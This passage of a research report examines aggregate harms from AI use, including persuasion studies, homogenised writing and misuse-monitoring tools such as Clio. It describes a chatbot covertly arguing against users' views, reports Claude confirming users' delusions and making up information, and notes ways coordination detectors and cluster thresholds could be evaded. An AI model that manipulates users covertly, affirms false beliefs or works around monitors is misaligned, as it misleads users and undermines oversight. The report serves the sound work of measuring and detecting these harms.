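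The case would be different if one person sent most of the letters. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the English Midlands who sent more than 500 seemingly AI-written emails about one application, including an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. A company could see that pattern in a single account, and limiting the account would remove most of the burden. When ten thousand residents each write once, there is no such account to limit, and a ban is not warranted.

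### How much intent-based rules already catch

A defender of intent-based rules can argue that all of this shows the rules miss little. The campaign app has an identifiable organiser, and its design is evidence of the organiser's purpose. If the app writes each post in a different voice and hides where the posts came from, the company can reasonably infer that the organiser wants one campaign to look like thousands of independent people. Some of the influencers involved in the rumour may know that the accusation is false or not care. The residents may be doing no harm at all, since the council asked for their views, and a rule that leaves them alone is working as it should.

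The argument is strongest for the residents. Their objections are not an abuse, even though a long queue can harm someone else, such as a family waiting for permission to adapt a house for a disabled child. The council can deal with that by adding staff or summarising similar letters together.

For the campaign app, the argument is right that the organiser should be regulated, but it makes the rule harder to enforce than necessary by tying it to motives. An organiser may sincerely believe that the app helps people who struggle to write, and may see no reason to put its name on their posts. The audience is misled whether or not the organiser is sincere. A duty to disclose the organiser's involvement would avoid a dispute about motives and leave supporters free to post.

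Usage policies work least well for the rumour. Acting against influencers who knowingly lie would help if the company could identify them, but some influencers believe what they post. Those influencers would not be breaking a rule against deception, and their requests would look like any other worried voter's.

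## Estimating the total harm of small effects on many people

Whether a rumour, a campaign app or a surge of letters deserves a response depends partly on how much harm it does in total. The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

total effect = people exposed × average effect on each person

Suppose 2 million people ask a chatbot about a referendum, and its answers lean slightly to one side. If the answers lower support for the measure by half a percentage point on average, about 10,000 people have changed their minds. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as a missed rent payment, the average effect is the chance of the harm times its size. The expected total harm is that average effect times the number of occasions.

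An average does not show who bears the harm. Everyone in the example might have become slightly less likely to support the measure, or 100,000 people might have become ten points less likely while the other 1.9 million did not change. Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

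An estimate should give the effect on separate groups, such as teenagers, as well as the average. Researchers should choose the groups before they look at the results. If they test twenty groups at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect one to look affected by chance, even if AI use affects none of them.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this calculation to Facebook links about Covid-19 vaccines. They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories, many of them accurate, that implied the vaccines were dangerous.

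To measure persuasion, the researchers first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of survey participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one rating, how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health, reliably predicted the headline's effect. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. Finally, they weighted each link's predicted effect by its number of views, using Facebook's data.

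The links had 2.7 billion views, or almost 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Flagged links had only 8.7 million of these views (0.3%), or one for every 27 users. In the experiments, false claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Averaged over 27 users, that is just over 0.05 points each, close to the study's estimate of 0.05 for all flagged links. The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view but had hundreds of millions of views, and the researchers estimated that they lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much.

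The most viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It was viewed more than six times as often as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it. The story could do harm even if neither the newspaper nor anyone who shared it meant to. A rule against false claims would not have covered it. Blocking every website with a low credibility rating would not have helped much either, because those sites accounted for only 5.1% of views.

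A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users would mean that about 5.3 million fewer people intended to get vaccinated. The researchers calculated that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen this content, a lower number presumably because people don't always do what they intend. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls the researchers' figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

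### What survey experiments leave uncertain

Participants in a survey experiment have to look at a headline, while Facebook users can scroll past it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that shows people a message mostly measures acceptance. View counts help estimate how many people receive a message, but a link can appear on a screen without anyone reading it.

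Stated intentions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But the paper treats whether the two kinds of effect are correlated as a separate question. If they aren't, ranking messages by their effects on attitudes could give a different order from ranking them by their effects on behaviour.

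The vaccine estimate is also uncertain because it extrapolates from 130 headlines to more than 13,000 links and assumes that people who saw a story on Facebook would respond as the survey participants did. Some regular readers of vaccine-sceptical stories may already have decided against vaccination, in which case another story would not have changed their decision.

These objections weaken the totals more than the comparison. If Facebook users paid half as much attention as survey participants, both estimates would halve and the ratio would stay at 46. The ranking would reverse only if the method exaggerated the effect of unflagged stories more than 46 times as much as that of flagged ones. But the ratio is probably less exact than it looks, because people saw many more unflagged stories, and the tenth may have affected them less than the first.

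### Why repeated exposure cannot simply be multiplied

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had people in the UK discuss political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, the persuasive effect had faded to between 36% and 42% of its initial size.

Suppose such a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the person has one every month for a year. The effects can't simply be added, because twelve shifts of 10 points would total 120. If 40% of the effect survives each month, the shift just after each conversation rises towards 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. But the study followed people for only one month. If the 4 points left after that month never faded, the shift after the twelfth conversation would be 54 points. The yearly total therefore depends heavily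 on how much the effect fades after the first month, which the study did not measure.

Repetition can also increase the effect of each exposure. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can change how credible it seems, and that a request for personal information may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. A later answer can correct an earlier mistake. The same ten conversations could therefore have a different total effect if they happened in a different order.

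Overload needs a different calculation because its harm depends on capacity. The planning office in the earlier example receives 250 letters a month and can read 200, so its backlog grows by 50, or 0.2 letters per sender. That average doesn't predict the backlog in other months. With 180 letters, there would be no new backlog, and with 500 it would grow by 300, or 0.6 letters per sender.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

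Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the effect of repeated exposure during ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

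Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's attitudes vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations.

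The number of people exposed matters here as much as it did on Facebook. Among 100 million users, a covert shift of 1 point is equivalent to a million changed opinions. Open persuasion that produced a shift of 21 points would be equivalent to 21 million if every user had such a conversation about the policy. If 2% of them did, the total would be 420,000, less than half the covert total.

However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. Across a whole country, many of those changes would cancel out, so the experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion would change national opinion by 1 point. To change the overall level of support, a provider would have to push everyone the same way. A chatbot with only a slight, unintended lean would probably have a smaller effect than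 one instructed to persuade.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that study results have not carried over to the outside world. In one experiment that Tadepalli describes, AI systems moved people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to this technology, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of its effects outside studies. That absence is a good reason to doubt that large effects are common, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of a point or less, because opinion changes that much for many other reasons and AI's share would be hard to notice.

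### When each user gains and the group loses

Some harms don't appear in any individual's results, so multiplying the average effect by the number of users can show a benefit where the group has suffered a loss. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Across 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, evaluators rated the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those people wrote alone.

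Each writer had a reason to use AI, but the group produced a narrower range of stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that are good for each person leave the group worse off. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who learn that AI ideas earn better ratings have an incentive to use them more, which could reduce the variety further.

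Research on other kinds of writing mostly supports the finding. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews several of these studies. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when written with a language model. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to generate ideas came up with more similar ideas as a group, though each felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

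The harm depends largely on whether style or content converges. A council loses little if residents' letters sound alike but still report different problems, but it may never hear about a fourth problem if the chatbot suggests the same three to everyone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of convergence, with AI help steering users towards viewpoints the model favours and shifting culturally distinct ways of writing towards the styles the model represents most strongly.

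*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which reveals little about someone who uses AI to improve their own draft. The paper also found no earlier study of how different ways of prompting a model affect uniformity. Experiments that give every writer the same model and task may exaggerate how much AI homogenizes writing, because people ordinarily ask different systems for help with different things.

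Researchers have started to examine whether the design of AI assistance affects the variety of what people write. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles, on the theory that a single assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* varies the stage at which a person contributes to a mostly automated writing process. If such changes preserve variety, providers could reduce the harm without restricting what anyone may write.

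### Exposure through other people's use

Epidemiologists already have methods for studying harms across whole populations that people cannot avoid by their own choices, such as air pollution. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose adapting these methods to AI. They distinguish personal exposure, from a person's own use of AI, from ambient exposure, which comes from the AI around them. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an insurer that uses AI to judge claims, or a relative who passes on a chatbot's medical advice.

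Ordinary experiments assume that giving AI to one participant does not affect another. Epidemiologists call it interference when this assumption fails. Suppose researchers give 500 of a town's residents a chatbot that drafts planning objections and give another 500 nothing. The extra letters lengthen the wait for a planning decision from four weeks to ten. Both groups wait ten weeks, so comparing them shows no effect, even though everyone waits six weeks longer.

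Researchers can deal with this by randomly choosing whole towns, instead of individuals, to get the chatbot and then comparing the towns' average waiting times. This includes harm to residents who never use the chatbot, but it takes many towns to be sure that a difference isn't due to chance. It also fails if people in different towns deal with the same office. For harms that spread through social contacts, Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that use data on who is connected to whom. These can separate the direct effect on users from the indirect effect on the people around them.

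Chatbots also adapt to each user, so an hour a day with the same system can mean homework help for one person and emotional support for another. Parikh and colleagues warn that a study that recorded only time would count both as the same exposure. Studies should therefore record what people use AI for and how much they depend on it. They should also compare several levels of use, because moderate use could be beneficial and heavy use harmful.

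### Who uses AI, and which version

People choose how much to use AI, so heavy users may have had more problems to begin with, as in the four-week chatbot experiment described earlier. Parikh and colleagues show how researchers could allow for this in a study of chatbots and depression in teenagers.

The proposed 12-month study would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression. It would measure use through the teenagers' own reports and app logs, since people often misjudge how much time they spend online. It would also record their earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use, so that researchers could compare teenagers who were similar at the start.

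Target trial emulation means planning an observational study around the experiment one would ideally run. It prevents some mistakes, such as attributing depression to chatbot use when the depression began first. It cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured, so a randomised trial is more convincing where one is practical and ethical.

A more basic limitation of AI companies' own logs is that they contain no data on non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking using only data on people who buy cigarettes. Logs can help establish a problem's prevalence, the share of conversations or users it affects, but they don't show how those users would have fared without AI.

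Surveys of the whole population can include people who don't use AI. In a 2025 US survey of 1,163 adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of people with a bachelor's degree or more. About 30% of Black adults used it for health, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, although some of these groups were small. Any harm or benefit from AI health advice will therefore be spread unevenly. But Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

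AI systems also change, sometimes during a study. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a comparison of 19 language models in which each tenfold increase in computing power made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. An estimate from an old model may therefore be too low for its successor. A year-long study may average the effects of several versions, so researchers need to record which version each person used and when.

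Parikh and colleagues recommend studying new laws, updates and changes to safety filters as natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups to compare. Such changes can be useful if they don't reach everyone at once. Suppose a provider releases a better tool for drafting legal documents in one region first, and court filings there rise by 30% while filings elsewhere rise by 10%. The tool may account for the 20-point difference if filings in both places would otherwise have followed the same trend. The US court records discussed earlier don't allow this kind of comparison.

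Providers are in the best position to create such comparisons because they decide when and where to release updates. They could release an update to different regions in random order and share the timing with independent researchers. Parikh and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to support this kind of research, much as drug companies must monitor drugs after they go on sale. AI companies currently control most of the data outsiders would need to study their products.

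## Detecting harmful patterns across many users

AI companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots, but they can still overlook a harm that many users cause together. If ten thousand people each get help with a sincere letter to the same council, the company's records show ten thousand successful conversations. Whether staff notice a pattern depends on whether their software examines single exchanges, one account's history, or conversations from many accounts. Some patterns are easier to find outside the AI service, for example on social media or in the council's inbox.

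### Classifiers for single exchanges

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. AI companies commonly run one on each request or answer, then count how often it flags each user. This takes little compute and works for requests that are dangerous no matter who sends them. But a sincere benefits appeal should score zero for harm, so adding up the scores of ten thousand appeals would not reveal any harm they cause together.

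Classifiers also look only for harms that someone has already listed (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*). There are far too many unflagged conversations for staff to read in search of other problems, and reading them would intrude on people's privacy.

Even for listed harms, classifiers make mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their characters' combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's policy banned. A company that counted flags to measure how common a problem was would therefore include some permitted conversations and miss some banned ones.

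### Summaries of one account's activity

Sumers and colleagues, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, developed hierarchical summarization for a version of Claude that could operate a computer, released in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Thousands of clicks from the same account might reveal which it is, even though one click doesn't.

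The method first uses a model to condense each exchange, which can be as long as a book, into a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report that describes the overall pattern of use, rates the potential harm, and cites exchanges that support the rating. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks suspicious, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

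Anthropic staff compared summaries from the first stage with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful, though both figures include summaries with minor faults. The reports from the second stage are harder to evaluate because their conclusions are more abstract, but Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged harms that nobody had listed, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

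The second stage usually combines exchanges from a single user, so it is better at finding accumulation than aggregation. If ten thousand residents each sent one letter, this stage would produce ten thousand unremarkable reports. A company could instead give the model summaries of every request about one council, but staff would first need a reason to choose that council.

### Grouping conversations from many accounts

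Clio is an Anthropic tool that groups conversations from many accounts by subject, without anyone having to name the subjects beforehand. It works in five steps:

1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its language, and summarises the request in a sentence or two.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into clusters.
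3. A model reads a sample from each cluster, compares it with similar conversations outside the cluster, and writes a title and description.
4. The model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing to narrow ones such as dark comedy.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by features such as size or growth.

Growth is the most useful of these features for finding aggregate harm. A cluster of benefits appeals that doubled in a month would stand out even if classifiers flagged none of them.

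Clio has already exposed a pattern that was invisible in single conversations, a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's policy, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating abuse and removed them. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also found several attempts at abuse that a search for matching text would have missed. This is good evidence that the method can detect abuse across accounts, but these were automated accounts producing spam, not benign users.

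Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections. A model picked out conversations about American politics, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain how the political system worked. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its broad policy at the time prohibited. Whether an activity found with Clio counted as a problem depended on the policy.

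To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, each with a known topic. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on artificial conversations about harmful topics. These tests show that Clio can identify broad subjects, but the researchers warn that it is unsuited to detecting rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. They treat its clusters as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically penalise accounts based on them.

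Cost is a minor obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so 100 million would have cost about $49,000 at the same rate.

### What Clio's privacy protections hide

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of each summary, and the software discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model then leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and a final check removes any description that still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

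These protections also make local harm harder to find. The summaries omit place names, and Clio does not support analysis by geography. Ten thousand objections to one housing development would probably be grouped with planning letters from everywhere else. Analysts could first filter for conversations about a particular town, but only if they already suspected a problem there.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This practice is easier to justify for a spam network than for a surge of sincere letters, where staff might examine someone's account only because many other people had written similar letters.

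Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because a spammer could use it to work out how large a campaign could grow before Clio gave it its own cluster. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how large a surge of ordinary use would have to be before the company noticed.

### How often conversations may distort beliefs

A company can find out whether a problem is growing without accusing any particular user. It can take a random sample of conversations, have a model rate them and report only the totals.

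Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1,499,397 consumer Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment. This occurs when AI use gives people false beliefs, leads them to judgements that don't reflect their own values, or leads them to act against those values. A cheaper model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,233 for disempowerment on a scale from none to severe.

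The model classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential for "reality distortion". In these conversations, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for instance. Some users believed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

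The 0.076% measures only potential, so some of these users may not have come to believe anything false. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may never notice the harm or may not return to tell the chatbot about it. But the evidence comes only from what users wrote, as the researchers did not interview them or check what they had done.

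The ratings are also uncertain. The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, so a person might have rated some of the model's severe cases as moderate. The stronger model rated 110,233 conversations and found severe reality distortion in only about 1%. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations, its mistakes could account for nearly the whole figure, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out.

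The method also errs in the other direction. In a separate test, the cheap model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates. Their margins of error account for chance in the sampling but not for wrong ratings.

The large differences between subjects are probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. If emotional conversations are harder to judge, rating errors could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

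User complaints would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average, while those who had acted against their own values were much less satisfied.

The conversations that users rated also suggest that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the kind of person who rates them may have changed over the year. Deleting conversations protects users, but it also removes the baseline a company would need to detect gradual change.

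### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives similar figures on mental health, with separate estimates for users and messages.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

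The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages mainly because one message can be enough to count a user who sent a hundred others that week. The definitions also differ slightly, since the figure for suicidal users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The 0.076% for Claude is a share of conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures.

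*ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025 at 560,000, and the number with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 1.2 million. By September 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the same shares of users were still affected, the numbers would have grown to at least 700,000 and 1.5 million. These larger figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, its methods and users' behaviour changed.

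OpenAI has since released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which measure time spent rather than distress. Teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

By OpenAI's estimates of distress, a bad answer from ChatGPT could be dangerous for 1.2 million users a week, so a response that failed 1% of them would fail 12,000 people. The estimates don't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis.

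### Why most flags are wrong when a problem is rare

A detector can be accurate on most conversations and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose a company searches 100 million conversations for severe reality distortion, and 0.076% of them contain it. Its detector catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without it. It would then flag about 72,000 conversations correctly and about 1 million wrongly.

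| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72,200 | 999,240 | 1,071,440 |
| Not flagged | 3,800 | 98,924,760 | 98,928,560 |
| Total | 76,000 | 99,924,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only 72,200 of the 1,071,440 flags are correct, so the detector's precision is about 7%. If the company warned or suspended everyone it flagged, about 93% of those actions would be mistakes.

Human reviewers could correct these mistakes, but reading the flags at two minutes each would take about 36,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce that many flags every day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

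A stricter detector would produce fewer false flags but miss more real cases. If it caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other conversations, about 82% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 30,400 cases instead of 3,800. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false flags to find a useful share of the people at risk. Accepting false flags is reasonable when a flag leads to a gentler answer or a helpline number, but harder to defend when it leads to a penalty.

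A company can also search where the problem is more common. Suppose the original detector looked for moderate or severe potential for disempowerment only in conversations about relationships, where the rate is about 8%. If it were as accurate there as before, almost 90% of its flags would be correct.

### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect detector

False flags are less of a problem for measuring prevalence, because a company can subtract the number it expects without knowing which flags are false. The share of conversations that a detector flags has two parts. The correct flags are the prevalence times the catch rate, and the false ones are the share of other conversations times the false-flag rate. Rearranging gives:

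prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, the detector flagged 1.0714% of conversations. Subtracting the false-flag rate of 1% leaves 0.0714%, and dividing by 0.94 gives the true prevalence, 0.076%. The company gets the right total even though 93% of the flags are wrong.

However, the company must know the false-flag rate very precisely, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is larger than the prevalence it is trying to measure. Suppose the real rate is 1.1% but the company still believes it is 1%. The detector flags about 1.17% of conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.18%, more than twice the true figure. If the real rate is 0.9%, the formula gives −0.03%, which is impossible.

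To measure a false-flag rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to test the detector on roughly 38,000 conversations it knew to be harmless. Measuring it to within 0.01 points would take about 3.8 million.

Checking a random sample of the flags is more efficient. If reviewers read 2,000 of them and found 135 real cases, the company could infer that about 72,000 of the flags were correct. Dividing by the 95% catch rate gives about 76,000 real cases in total. Sampling error would leave a range of about 64,000 to 88,000, which is accurate enough for most decisions. But reviewers would have to read 1,865 private conversations that were not real cases.

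This method still depends on the catch rate, which is hard to measure because missed cases are rare. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 26,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case. Companies can test a detector on artificial cases instead, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Changes in prevalence are easier to measure than prevalence itself. If the detector's false-flag rate stays the same every month, a rise in the share it flags must come from more real cases, even if nobody knows the exact rate. In the example, a rise from 1.07% to 1.14% would mean that prevalence had roughly doubled. A new version of the chatbot could make this comparison unreliable by writing in a style that causes more detector errors, so the company should recheck the detector's errors after every major update.

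### Accounts that post the same thing at the same time

Researchers without access to a chatbot's records can look for coordination on social media. They list pairs of accounts that shared the same link within a short time of each other, such as a minute. They keep only the pairs that did this repeatedly, since twenty matches are probably not a coincidence, though one may be. They then look for groups of accounts connected by many of these pairs.

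Repeated matches show that accounts are responding to the same thing but not why, as Rogers and Righetti found on Facebook. Trade union members who get an email at noon asking them to share a petition, or football fans who share their club's announcements as soon as they appear, can produce the same pattern as a network of fake accounts. Treating every coordinated group as suspicious would therefore penalise a lot of genuine activism.

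AI weakens these signals by varying the wording, as in cyborg propaganda, so researchers have to compare meanings instead of searching for identical text. But people who independently hold the same opinion also write posts with similar meanings. For example, 500 residents who complain that a junction is dangerous may all be using one campaign's app, or may be writing from their own experience of crossing there.

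Timing can help distinguish between these explanations, but an organiser can tell the app to spread the posts over several days. Combining timing with topics, wording and signs of AI use, as Grimme did, makes evasion harder.

These methods also work only if users coordinate to some degree. If residents write about the junction in different weeks without having heard of one another, the timing of their letters may not be unusual, even if the letters together overwhelm the council.

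### The AI-written share of many documents

An institution can estimate how much of the text it receives comes from AI without deciding who wrote any particular document. Researchers collect both texts that people wrote before chatbots were common and AI-written texts of the same kind, then compare how often certain words appear in each set.

Suppose the word "furthermore" appears in 2% of old objection letters and 30% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 9% of this year's letters, the AI-written share is about (9 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or 25%. This is the same correction as for the imperfect detector, with "furthermore" as the detector. The word doesn't prove that any single letter was AI-written, since some people have always used it. In practice, researchers combine many words so that the estimate depends less on any one of them. The estimate Lovén cites for peer reviews at AI conferences came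 from this kind of comparison.

A detector that judges documents one at a time can also give a useful total if researchers test it on older texts. Shah and Levy's detector flagged almost none of the court complaints from before chatbots became widespread, so false positives cannot explain most of the 18% that it flagged in early 2026.

The reference texts go out of date, however, because new models use different words and people may start using chatbot phrases in their own writing. Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI-written, because one claimant may have asked a chatbot only to correct the grammar while another had it write everything.

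The share of letters written by AI is more useful for working out the cause of a surge than for detecting one. A high share is not a harm in itself, since a council that can read all its letters has no backlog even if AI wrote most of them. Letters that people wrote themselves can also overwhelm a council.

### Watching for surges where requests arrive

The institution that receives the requests is usually best placed to notice that it has too many. It can count them no matter which chatbot people used, and it knows how many its staff can handle.

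Suppose the planning office that can read 200 letters a month normally receives 150. If people wrote independently, chance would rarely push the total above about 187, which is three standard deviations above the average. A month with 190 letters would be a warning before any backlog formed. In practice, letters arrive in bursts because one unpopular project can prompt dozens, so the office should base its alarm threshold on how much its monthly totals varied in past years.

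The office should also track pages or reading time, because a surge can consist of longer letters as well as more of them.

An institution can see that demand has risen but often can't tell why, as the German social courts found. An AI company could help by checking whether related requests to its chatbot rose at the same time. Even if they did, AI use would be only one possible cause, but if they stayed flat while demand doubled, that company's chatbot would probably not be the explanation.

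### What one company cannot count

Each AI company sees only its own users. Suppose five companies each help with 2,000 of the 10,000 letters sent to a council in a month, and each investigates a subject only when it receives 5,000 requests about it in a month. None of them would investigate, although the total is twice that threshold.

Companies could reduce this problem by measuring the same things in the same way. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that others can repeat their study on different chatbots. They expect the results to vary because models behave differently and attract different people.

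Companies could also share monthly totals for each subject without sharing any conversations. These totals would count someone twice if they used two chatbots for the same letter, and would leave out models that people run on their own computers. Business use is another gap. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers, which would include a campaign app that writes posts for thousands of supporters. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some software that connects directly to its models, but not certain trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

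More detailed totals would make local surges easier to find, but they could also expose the people involved. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even anonymous results can reveal something sensitive about a whole community. A report that many people in one small town had asked for help with eviction notices might alert the local court to a coming surge, but landlords and lenders could also learn from it that the town's tenants were in trouble.

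## Setting a risk threshold for a whole population

Once a company knows how common a problem is, it has to decide how much is too much. A population-level risk threshold is a limit on the total or average harm across everyone affected. Exceeding it triggers action, whether or not any user broke a rule. Air pollution limits work this way, since a city can breach them even if each driver contributes only a little. Governments and AI companies have adopted several kinds of threshold for AI, but most concern what a model can do or how much damage one event could cause.

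### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must consider extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets several, including one for models that help people with modest resources carry out severe biological or chemical attacks. The company tests new models for such abilities before their first release. It defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", so sincere letters that overwhelm a court would not count as misuse, however many there were.

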